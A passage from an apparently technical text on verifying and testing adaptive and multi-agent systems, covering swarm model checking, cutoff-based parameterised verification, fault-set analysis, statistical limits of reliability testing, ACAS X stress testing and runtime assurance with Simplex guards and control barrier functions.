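The 0.59 is calculated over every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, so it is not the chance that a particular swarm keeps up its energy. In simulations of 100 robots, the swarm lost energy when the chance of finding food was below 0.5 and gained energy when it was above. The 0.59 therefore seems to reflect mainly how much of the tested range is favourable. An operator who knew that the chance of finding food was 0.2, for example, could expect the swarm to fail.

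Konur and colleagues describe the 0.31 as the probability that a swarm that exceeds 3,000,000 units will also finish above that level. But the formula they checked counts a swarm that never reaches 3,000,000 as a failure, so the 0.31 is a different probability. A model checker can establish only that a formula holds, so someone still has to validate the formula against the requirement.

The counters also make the model much less random. If 100 robots are searching and each has a 0.3 chance of finding food, the model moves exactly 30 of them to grabbing. In a real swarm of independent robots, the number would usually fall between 21 and 39. This variation may hardly affect the total energy of 500 robots, but safety requirements often concern rare events that depend on it, such as too many robots being away from their posts at once.

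### Small groups that settle the question for large ones

The swarm results only cover groups of up to 500 robots. An owner who may keep adding robots needs a result for every group size, but no algorithm can give one for every design. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) presents a technique that works for some designs. It finds a cutoff, which is a group size large enough that checking groups up to that size shows whether the property holds for every larger group.

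In the railway tunnel example, the property to check is that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it "knows" that no other train is there. In this kind of logic, a train knows a fact if that fact is true in every reachable situation that looks the same to that train. The cutoff is two trains of each kind. That model has only 64 reachable states, and Kouvaros's program checked it in less than a second. The result applies to any number of trains, including the 40 of each kind that the ordinary method could not handle.

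Two trains of each kind are enough because the small model can simulate any larger system. If a third priority train passes through the tunnel in the larger system, the small model stays in its current state. By the time one of the small model's own trains needs the tunnel, the larger system's controller has returned to the state it was in before the third train arrived, so the small model can take the same step. Any collision in the larger system would therefore also occur in the small model.

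The argument depends on several assumptions. Every unit must be a copy of one of a fixed number of templates, each with a finite number of states. In the tunnel model, trains may act alone, interact with the controller one at a time, or all act together. Whenever a train is ready for a step that involves the controller, the controller must be ready for it too. In effect, the controller manages something that one unit uses at a time and resets after each use. If a design doesn't meet this last condition, the quick method gives no answer, and a slower one may never finish.

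When units of different kinds interact in pairs, the cutoff also depends on what each unit needs from its partners. Kouvaros modelled another food-collecting swarm, in which a robot can spot a food source only if the source is still in the state "not found". The number of other sources in that state makes no difference. For a property that mentions one robot and one food source, the small model needs one extra robot and two extra sources to supply every partner state that could matter, so the cutoff is two robots and three food sources. The largest model has 648 reachable states, and checking it also took less than a second.

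A cutoff can show that a design fails at every larger size. In the alpha algorithm, robots try to stay together by turning back when they have too few neighbours. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) had found that three robots could fail to stay connected, and Kouvaros asked whether more robots would help. For one version of the algorithm on a five-by-five grid, his program found a cutoff of three robots after 507 seconds and finished the whole check, covering 177,243 states, in 532 seconds. It checked whether every robot knows it will keep regaining contact, and found that this property fails however many robots are added.

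With three robots, the failure occurs if two set off east and the third sets off west. The third then turns round and follows the others east forever without catching up. This shows that the robots can separate permanently, but not how likely that is. The result may depend on the model's perfect timing. Real robots differ slightly in speed, so the third might catch up or fall further behind.

These models assume that every robot works. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) later added faults to the templates, so that a check could cover groups of any size that include faulty robots.

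### Finding the faults that defeat reorganization

A factory cell can survive many faults by reassigning jobs, but an assessor needs to know which combinations of faults it cannot survive. Habermaier used a model checker to find them. The hazard was having no valid arrangement of jobs left. He called a set of faults critical if the hazard can occur with no faults outside the set, and minimal if every fault in the set is necessary.

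The analysis starts with no faults, then tries each fault alone, then each pair, and so on. Any set of faults that contains a critical set is also critical, so the program can skip it.

One of his example cells has four robots, three carts and 19 faults that the cell can detect and try to work around. The analysis found 42 minimal critical sets in 10.1 seconds. Some are obvious, such as the loss of all four drills. The loss of one particular cart is critical by itself because only that cart can carry workpieces away from the robot where they enter. Another set combines three broken drills with two blocked routes, which leaves one working drill that no cart can reach.

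An engineer could easily miss that last set in an ordinary fault tree. Analysts usually build these trees of an accident's causes by hand and have to predict how the system will behave. They could list "all drills fail" as a cause without noticing that a drill can be working but out of reach. The tree also describes a fixed structure, while the cell changes its structure whenever it reorganizes. A robot that picks up the wrong tool does no harm while it has no job, but the same fault can damage workpieces once the cell assigns it a job.

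Reorganization does not protect against faults that the cell cannot detect. Habermaier analysed these faults separately and found that every minimal critical set contained just one. A misplaced workpiece or a wrongly chosen tool was enough to cause damage, however many spare robots the cell had. For these faults, better sensors would therefore improve safety more than extra robots.

Analysing the two kinds of fault separately also greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. The small cell has 19 detectable faults and 16 undetectable ones, so separating them cuts the total from 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, to 2¹⁹ + 2¹⁶, or fewer than 600,000. Even so, analysing a cell with 28 detectable faults took 4.8 hours. The program had to check more than ten million fault sets, and the largest of the 141 minimal critical sets contained 11 faults.

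An analysis that takes hours is too slow to run each time a cell reorganizes, so Habermaier looked for ways to speed it up. His second case was a plant that fills containers with personalized medicine. For a version with seven stations, hints about which large fault sets were probably safe reduced the time for a complete analysis from 66 minutes to 90 seconds. Wrong hints waste time but cannot make the program miss a critical set.

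For the largest version, with ten stations and 32 faults, he used a faster mode that triggers each fault at the first opportunity instead of trying every possible moment. The analysis still took 1 day and 8 hours without hints, but about 6 minutes with the better set of hints.

The faster mode can miss critical sets that depend on timing. Suppose a station fails just after a half-filled container has moved onto the belt that leads to it. The container can't reach another station, and the plant may not have enough ingredients left to replace it. If the station had failed earlier, the plant would have sent the container along another belt, so an analysis that triggers the fault early finds no problem. The two modes found the same critical sets in the six versions that Habermaier analysed both ways. He suggested using the faster mode before restarting the plant and running the complete analysis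 afterwards. The plant would then already be running when the complete analysis found any critical set that the faster mode had missed.

### Groups controlled by neural networks

The robots in these models follow rules that an engineer can draw as a diagram, but a neural network has no such diagram. Its inputs are also continuous, so a checker cannot list them all. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Each neuron then has two modes, and once the modes are fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. Twenty neurons have up to about a million combinations of modes, and up to about a trillion if the checker follows the network for two steps.

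*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes checking a neural network alone from checking it together with the machine it controls. The combined check is harder, and the tools can struggle with even one machine. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify the controller of a single gliding drone and found that the task differed substantially from the benchmarks in the field's annual competitions. They made the controller more robust with special training methods, but judged those methods limited in scope and usefulness.

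*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for checking several neural networks that have memory and interact with an uncertain environment. The method can show that something never happens, not just that it doesn't happen within a set number of steps. The model must consist of linear pieces, so air resistance, which grows roughly with the square of speed, would have to be approximated with straight segments. Engineers would then have to allow for the approximation error.

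Work on lines of vehicles has done the most to reduce the effect of group size on verification. Researchers train a controller together with a certificate, a second network that works much like a Lyapunov function. A checker must then show that the certificate meets its conditions throughout a range of states. Because vehicles in a line have similar neighbours, the checker can verify a few representative vehicles and reuse the result for the others.

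*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this to lines that mix automated and human-driven vehicles. Verifying 50 vehicles took about 18 minutes on average. Training and verifying the whole line from scratch did not finish within four hours.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses certificates to show that vehicles reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The developers trained and verified a controller and certificates for a line of three vehicles, then reused them for longer lines without further verification. The full method did not finish with 30 or 300 vehicles. The three-vehicle check works like a cutoff, but only for lines whose added vehicles and connections match those already verified. A heavily loaded lorry, for example, could fail to match because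 it brakes differently.

In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) studied the more general problem of verifying systems with any number of agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

### From the model to the machine

Engineers leave physical details out of a model to make searching it possible, but some of those details can be what makes a group dangerous. Konur and colleagues left out the way robots swerve to avoid each other, although the earlier model they adapted had included it, so their robots lose no time to swerving, however many share the arena. *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, by Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, models aircraft searching for a target but leaves out collisions and aircraft getting lost. In Habermaier's cell, carts move and robots change tools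 instantly. That is reasonable for finding out whether an arrangement exists, but such a model cannot be used to check whether the cell meets a 30-second limit on reorganizing.

A fault analysis is also complete only for the faults on its list. If nobody thought of a cart stopping halfway and blocking another cart, the program will not find it.

A checker can calculate a result to many decimal places even when the probabilities it uses are rough estimates. The food-collecting swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below 0.5. If engineers measured that chance in 100 trials and got 0.52, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.62, so they could not tell whether the swarm would gain or lose energy. Checking the whole range would at least show that both outcomes are possible. The chance may also change from place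 to place, or fall when several robots search the same area.

A result applies only to the rules in the model, so it may not hold after learning changes them. In the group that had to agree on a speed, 19 units were stable when each moved by 0.1 of the sum of its differences from the others. If learning raised that figure by a tenth, to 0.11, the differences would be multiplied by 1 − 0.11 × 19 = −1.09 at each step, and the group would diverge.

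Learning can also undermine the methods that make large groups practical to check. Counting depends on the robots being interchangeable, and cutoffs depend on their being copies of a few templates. If the robots each learn from their own experience, they are no longer copies, and the results of checking two or three cannot be extended to the rest.

Engineers can retrain all the robots together and verify each new version before release. They can also build a model that lets each robot take any action within its limits, without specifying which. If the property holds for every choice, it holds for whatever the robots learn within those limits. This makes the search larger, and the check may reject a design because of behaviour that no robot would ever learn. Each robot must then enforce the same limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes "shields" that do this for reinforcement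 learning by constraining a program's behaviour during training and use.

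## Testing and simulation, and how much they can show

Proofs and model checks apply to a model, so engineers still have to test whether the real system behaves the same way. A test can reveal a fault within minutes, but it takes much longer to show that dangerous faults are rare enough.

If a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*), which is about 5 per cent when *λ* = 3/*T*. So after *T* hours without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident, in the classical sense, that the rate is no higher than 3/*T*. This holds for real service only if the test hours have the same mix of conditions.

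| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 identical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, so the tester needs over 50% more hours to show the same limit. Functions that act only on demand are easier to test. The pressure relief system that is allowed to fail once in 200 demands needs about 600 successful trials, which a test rig could complete in weeks.

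Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that there is no practical way to avoid the extremely long tests needed to measure the reliability of the most critical software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear on average.

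They also examined ways to shorten the test. One was to extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as engineers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another way was to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the whole test is expected to take only 16 days. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so this method would save little time.

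Combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

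### What earlier evidence can add

The classical calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results arrive. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on them when a test produces no failures.

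Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors only for the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the answer from the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs. Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and wants to claim that it is below some larger value *p*. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly *ε*, with probability *θ*, or just above *p*. After *n* hours or miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is then at least

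*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical method, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who was 10 per cent sure of this would need 476 million.

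By the same formula, an assessor in aviation who started with 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour would need about 755 million failure-free hours, instead of 3 billion, to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. A single unit would still take 86,000 years to complete them. Prior confidence of 95 per cent would remove the need for any testing, because the assessor would already have the required confidence. The argument would then depend entirely on the basis for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence such as the verification of a relatively simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning.

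Conservative inference can also require more testing than the classical method. In an example with 43 fatalities, it required 79 billion miles of driving to show that cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by the classical calculation.

Safety assessments also depend on the quality of the records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures without classifying them as false alarms or missed hazards. They found that such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors tried to use them cautiously.

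### When the system changes during the count

Like the earlier bound on a model's error rate, these calculations cover only the version that engineers tested. Butler and Finelli noted that a time-varying failure rate requires even more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours without a failure. If they all run the same frozen software, the record covers 300,000 hours and supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each aircraft has learned from its own flights, there are 100 different systems, each with at most 3,000 hours of evidence. The limit for any one of them is then 10⁻³ per hour, and even that assumes the system didn't change during those hours.

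An assessor could instead treat the learning rule as the thing under test and the 100 aircraft as samples of what it produces. The 300,000 hours would then support a claim about the average failure rate during an aircraft's first 3,000 hours of learning, but would give no direct evidence about the next 3,000.

Evidence from an old version can still count towards a new one if there is good reason to think that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million fatality-free miles and an updated version of it:

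| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last case, the update needs more than twice as many miles as the original did, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the original but has only the comparison as grounds for trusting the update. A car that changed weekly would need a new comparison each time.

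Changes in the environment raise a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving. With assumed prior beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. When the car had already completed 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raised confidence from 84 to 90 per cent that it would fail in fewer than one scenario in 1,000, and further winter driving would have added little.

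Tests of a learning system may also be correlated, since each run can start with what the system learned in the previous one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that observing some failures can allow confidence in a reliability claim to grow towards certainty. This is probably because an occasional failure shows that the results vary, while an unbroken run of successes could mean that the tests keep repeating one result.

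### Choosing what to test

Testers of an adaptive system have to choose its starting state and learning history as well as its environment. For two of the earlier examples, they might begin with these:

| | Camera network | Flight controller |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No learned links; correct links; links that are wrong because someone moved a camera | Gain at its lower limit, ideal value or upper limit |
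| Environment | One walker; a crowd; one camera out of service | Calm air; gusts; a damaged control surface |
| Learning history | A quiet week; a busy week; a week with a corridor closed | Steady cruise; an hour of large commands; repeated sensor faults |

Setting the starting state directly is quick, but it may create a state that the system would never reach in service. Running the system through a learning history takes longer but produces only states that can occur.

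Each column has 27 combinations of one state, one environment and one history. Nine well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of entries from different rows, but they can miss a failure that occurs only with a particular state, environment and history together.

Testers also have to repeat each combination with different random numbers and orders of events. Thirty runs without a failure could still occur with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Testers would need about 3,000 successful camera handovers to support the suggested requirement that no more than one in 1,000 should lose a person for over two seconds.

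Repeated runs also show how much the results vary. If nine reorganizations of a factory cell take 10 seconds each and the tenth takes 100 seconds, the average is 19 seconds, which is within the 30-second limit even though one run exceeded it.

### Judging many acceptable outcomes

A test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a test result is correct. For conventional software, it can often compare the output with one expected answer. A self-organizing system may have many acceptable answers, so its oracle has to check whether the result meets certain conditions.

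Eberhardinger generated such oracles automatically from a model of the system's goals. The model specifies which goals may lapse while the system reorganizes, and software converts the requirements into a monitor and then into an oracle. For the factory cell, an oracle could check that the robots stop in time after a fault and that they restart only in an arrangement that meets the invariant.

A cell that never restarts is harder to judge, because the tester has to find out whether a valid arrangement existed. A separate program can try all six assignments of three robots, but larger cells need a more efficient reference program. Eberhardinger used back-to-back testing, which runs an executable model alongside the real implementation and compares their results.

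Records from real service can also fail to show whether a system acted correctly. If a safety monitor brakes a car and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. That usually requires a simulator, so errors in the simulator can also make the oracle wrong.

### Learning how to make a group fail

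Random tests may never produce the sequence of events that makes a group misbehave. Jörg Denzinger's team at the University of Calgary therefore used machine learning to search for such sequences. The search program starts with random sequences, runs the group on each, and combines or alters the most damaging ones. According to Denzinger, the program scores how close the group comes to the unwanted behaviour after every interaction and adds up the scores. The search can therefore use a sequence that almost causes a failure to find one that does.

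In *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009) tested two simulated delivery vehicles on a ten-by-ten grid. The vehicles had no central dispatcher and followed artificial scents that spread from the places where goods were waiting. A search program chose the pickup points, the destinations and the time of each request, and tried to make the vehicles travel as far as possible compared with a very good route.

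With four to ten deliveries, the worst sequences made the vehicles travel an average of about 3.5 times as far as necessary, over five searches for each number of deliveries. In the worst case, with four deliveries, they travelled 76.2 units when 15.3 would have been enough. However, the short route served the requests in reverse order of arrival, which a dispatcher could plan only by knowing future requests. Part of the difference therefore comes from missing information rather than poor coordination.

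Hudson and colleagues then added an adviser that learned which requests kept recurring and told some vehicles to leave certain pickups to others. The search now produced pairs of sequences. The vehicles repeated the first sequence until the adviser had adapted to it, and the second was meant to exploit what the adviser had learned. With the worst pairs, the vehicles travelled about twice as far as they would have without the advice. A test with only the second sequence would have missed this weakness.

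Denzinger's group also tested simulated patrol and interception policies for two Canadian harbours and found problems in them. The group generated the attackers' plans with particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly adjusts many candidate plans towards the best ones found so far. Such a search needs several measures of success, ranked by priority. For example, it might first check whether an attacking boat reaches its target, and then how close the unsuccessful boats come.

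Thornton, Flanagan and Denzinger (2010), in *Creating and Evaluating Goal Ordering Structures*, found that the position of a new measure in this order could greatly improve or worsen the results. If a search finds no weakness, the patrol may be sound, or the scoring may have misdirected the search. These searches also give only a lower limit on how bad things can get and don't show how often the bad sequences would occur in service.

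### Stress testing ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. Likelihood matters because almost any collision-avoidance system will fail if another aircraft swerves into the plane's path at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

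Their simulator used random numbers to decide how pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and the search program controlled the seeds for those numbers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this avoided the need to control every part of a complicated simulator directly. The program earned a reward for causing a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It lost points for unlikely events and, if there was no near collision, for the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. It then spent more of its runs on the most promising sequences.

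| What the program searched for | Starting situations | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X failures with two aircraft | 100 | In 18 situations |
| ACAS X failures with three aircraft | 100 | In 25 situations |
| Cases where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
| Cases where TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

These figures are not failure rates, because the situations were already likely to lead to a near collision and the program then steered them towards one. They do show how much the search helped, since ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time. Separate studies estimated the actual risk using up to 75 million simulated encounters, and found that ACAS X reduced the chance of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent compared with TCAS.

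Some of the near collisions with three aircraft happened because the systems coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to decide which aircraft will climb and which will descend. In rare cases, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. Tests with two aircraft could not have revealed this. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

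TCAS handled delay poorly. In one encounter, it reversed its instructions while the pilots were still responding to the earlier ones. The aircraft crossed in altitude three times and then nearly collided.

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X, and the results contributed to its certification case. RTCA, the US aviation standards body, accepted the system in September 2018. Adaptive stress testing is unusual among search methods in having contributed to a certification case, but ACAS X does not learn in flight. For a system that does, the search would also have to control the learning history, as Hudson and colleagues' paired sequences did.

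### Simulating rare events

A search can find a failure but cannot measure how often it will occur. Ordinary random simulation can estimate the frequency, but a one-in-a-billion event would need billions of runs. Henk Blom and Bert Bakker used a faster method to study airborne self-separation, in which pilots and onboard equipment keep aircraft apart without air traffic controllers. Researchers had argued since the 1990s about whether this could be safe in heavy traffic, and successful simulator trials with pilots had not settled the question.

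The method divides the path to a collision into stages. Suppose one simulated flight in 100 gets into a conflict, one in 100 of those comes dangerously close, and two further stages have the same odds. The chance of completing all four is then one in 100 million. The program runs many simulations, copies those that reach the first stage, and continues from there, repeating this at each stage. With 10,000 runs per stage, it needs 40,000 in total, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 100 million on average to produce one collision.

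This gives an unbiased estimate only if the saved state contains everything that affects what happens next, so for an adaptive system it must include all the learned parameters. A program that saved an aircraft's position but reset its controller's learned gains would estimate the risk of a different system.

Blom and colleagues describe the design that Blom and Bakker simulated. Each aircraft broadcasts its planned path and revises that path until it conflicts with no other aircraft's plan. A second, short-term function changes the aircraft's course if a conflict remains. The simulation used three times the traffic of a busy European sector on a busy day in 2005.

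The estimated chance of two aircraft passing within a given distance fell steeply between 5.3 and 4.3 NM, so the system usually stopped aircraft from getting much closer than the 5 NM minimum. Aircraft came within two-thirds of the minimum less often than under current controllers in UK airspace. When Blom and Bakker disabled the planning function, the steep fall disappeared, so the short-term function could not maintain this separation alone. Raising traffic to six times the 2005 level caused no sudden breakdown, and wind forecast errors of up to 30 metres per second reduced the margin only moderately.

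Blom and colleagues conclude that the results "clearly support" those who believe in self-separation. The results do support this design under the conditions in the model. However, the estimated risk hardly fell between 4.3 and about 1 NM, because it depended on how often the supporting equipment failed. The modellers assumed that failure rate, so the final risk estimate can be no more reliable than their assumption.

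### Checking the simulator

Everdij, Blom and Stroeve developed a method for estimating how far a simulator's errors could change its results. Analysts first list the differences between the model and reality, including uncertain parameters, missing hazards, and procedures that people may not follow as written. They then estimate the size or probability of each difference, calculate its effect on the risk, and combine the effects into an overall correction and a range of uncertainty.

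Analysts test an uncertain parameter by changing its value and running the simulation again. For example, if the risk is proportional to the square of the pilots' response time, it is 44 per cent higher when pilots take six seconds to respond instead of the assumed five. A hazard missing from the simulation has no value to change, so analysts have to estimate how likely it is and how much it would matter.

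Simulators are easiest to compare with real operations when the events are common. Blom and colleagues estimate that pilots and controllers take 10 to 100 actions per flight hour, that incidents occur about once in 10,000 hours, and that mid-air collisions occur about once in a billion hours. A simulator can match the actions and incidents closely and still be wrong about collisions, which depend on combinations that rarely appear in the data.

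Search programs can expose some simulator errors because they look for anything that produces a failure. In several of the ACAS X near collisions, a pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that would have alerted the pilot. Simulator errors that hide failures are harder to notice. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay of three or five seconds, so the search could not find failures caused by a bad measurement or a pilot who did not respond.

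Greater scale does not correct such errors. By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. If each simulated mile were as good as a real one, this would be far more than the 275 million miles needed for the classical comparison with human drivers. Language models can now write large numbers of test scenarios, which may reveal faults that human testers would not think of. But testers can't estimate a failure rate from even a million of these scenarios unless they know how often each kind occurs in service. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define driving conditions by these frequencies as well as by which scenarios are possible. They plan to add a measure of how well a set of test scenarios represents the intended conditions.

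## Guarding an adaptive component while it runs

Engineers cannot run an adaptive controller for three billion hours to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. They may not need that test if they use runtime assurance, in which a simpler program that they can verify takes control before the adaptive controller does harm. Runtime assurance can protect against faults that nobody anticipated, as long as they affect something the simpler program measures. Unlike the result checker in the factory cell, a guard on a moving machine must check continuously and act in time.

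### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Most designs descend from Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An untrusted controller does the normal work. A verified backup can keep the machine safe but may do little else, and a verified monitor selects which of the two drives the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the proof that the guard works does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, as with a result checker. The proof therefore still holds when that controller changes itself.

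The standards organisation ASTM turned this idea into F3269, which it first published in 2017 for drones. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. Its guard works like this:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data for values that are out of range or inconsistent with one another.
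2. The monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the untrusted component's commands, with a trigger threshold.
3. If they cross the threshold, the monitor selects a backup and a switch connects it to the aircraft.
4. The backup keeps the aircraft within a set of outer bounds and, where possible, brings it back inside the threshold.
5. The monitor may then return control to the untrusted component.

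If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the guard has failed. The designer must also determine the guard's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which both the monitor and the backup are known to work. Suppose a vehicle's brakes work on wet and dry floors, but its scanner works only indoors. The guard then covers indoor floors, wet or dry, and the operator must not use the vehicle anywhere else.

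### The states from which the backup can recover

A factory vehicle moves at 2 m/s towards a stack of crates. Its backup is to brake, which takes 0.2 seconds to begin and then slows the vehicle at 2 m/s². The vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop: 0.4 m before the brakes act and 1.0 m while they do. If it is only 1.0 m from the crates, it can no longer avoid hitting them, and even if it triggers the backup immediately, it will hit them at about 1.3 m/s.

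The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle within its recoverable set. This is the set of states from which the backup, if it started now, would keep the machine safe from then on. For a vehicle at distance *d* and speed *v*, the set contains every state in which

*d* ≥ 0.2*v* + *v*²/4.

A threshold of 1.4 m would still be too short. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle can travel 0.2 m between checks. If the scanner can also overestimate the distance by 0.1 m, the monitor has to brake when the measured distance falls below 1.7 m. This assumes that something other than the monitor limits the vehicle to 2 m/s. If the untrusted controller could accelerate at 1 m/s² until the brakes took hold, the vehicle would reach 2.3 m/s and the threshold would have to be 2.07 m.

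Simplex monitors can make this allowance automatically. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a monitor that checks whether the machine would stay safe if the untrusted controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over for good. If so, the controller runs for that interval. If not, the backup takes over at once, while it can still keep the machine safe. This works only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every cycle. Each check that the vehicle's computer misses uses up another 0.2 m, so an untrusted program that can freeze the computer can also disable the guard.

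Few machines have a recoverable set that can be written as a simple formula. Engineers can calculate a set in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods scale poorly and may exclude many safe states. The system can instead simulate the backup from its current state during operation and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a standstill or, for an aircraft, a holding circle. This copes better with changing surroundings, but longer simulated paths are more sensitive to measurement and model errors.

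### Handing control back

Suppose the vehicle's guard starts braking at 1.7 m and returns control to the untrusted controller as soon as the threshold allows. The threshold shrinks as the vehicle slows. With an accurate scanner, the vehicle meets the threshold again at about 0.67 m/s, and the untrusted controller can accelerate. The guard then brakes again, and the vehicle approaches the crates in a series of jerks. This rapid switching, known as chattering, can wear out brakes and throw off loads.

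A latched guard keeps control until a separate condition holds. The vehicle's guard might wait until the next 3 m of the path have been clear for a full second, or until a person resets it. Waiting longer prevents more chattering but keeps the vehicle out of service for longer. ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching and to make sure that switching controllers does not itself cause a dangerous jolt.

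### Filtering the command

Instead of replacing the controller's command, a guard can change it just enough to keep the machine safe. Such a safety filter often uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin *h* may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. A Lyapunov function, by contrast, must never increase, which is a stricter demand because it draws the machine towards one state.

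If the machine follows d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, the condition becomes

∇*h* · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + *αh* ≥ 0.

Here ∇*h* describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. At every step, out of the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the requested command.

For the vehicle, ignore the 0.2-second delay for now and let *h* = *d* − *v*²/4. If *u* is the acceleration, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/2, and the filter allows only

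*u* ≤ 2*αh*/*v* − 2.

With *α* = 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, a filter and a switching guard based on the same *h* would act as follows:

| Distance to the crates | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Switching guard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 m/s² | Does nothing |
| 3 m | 0 | Does nothing |
| 2 m | −1 m/s² | Does nothing |
| 1 m | −2 m/s² | Brakes fully |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than it would with *α* = 4. At that value, it would let the vehicle hold its speed until 1.5 m, then brake much harder.

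To use this inequality, the designer has to know *f* and *g*, at least within limits. The command also has to affect d*h*/d*t* directly. If the designer had used *h* = *d*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter could not change it directly by adjusting the command. Finally, some command within the machine's limits must always satisfy the inequality. At the edge of the set, the vehicle needs an acceleration of exactly −2 m/s², which its brakes can just provide.

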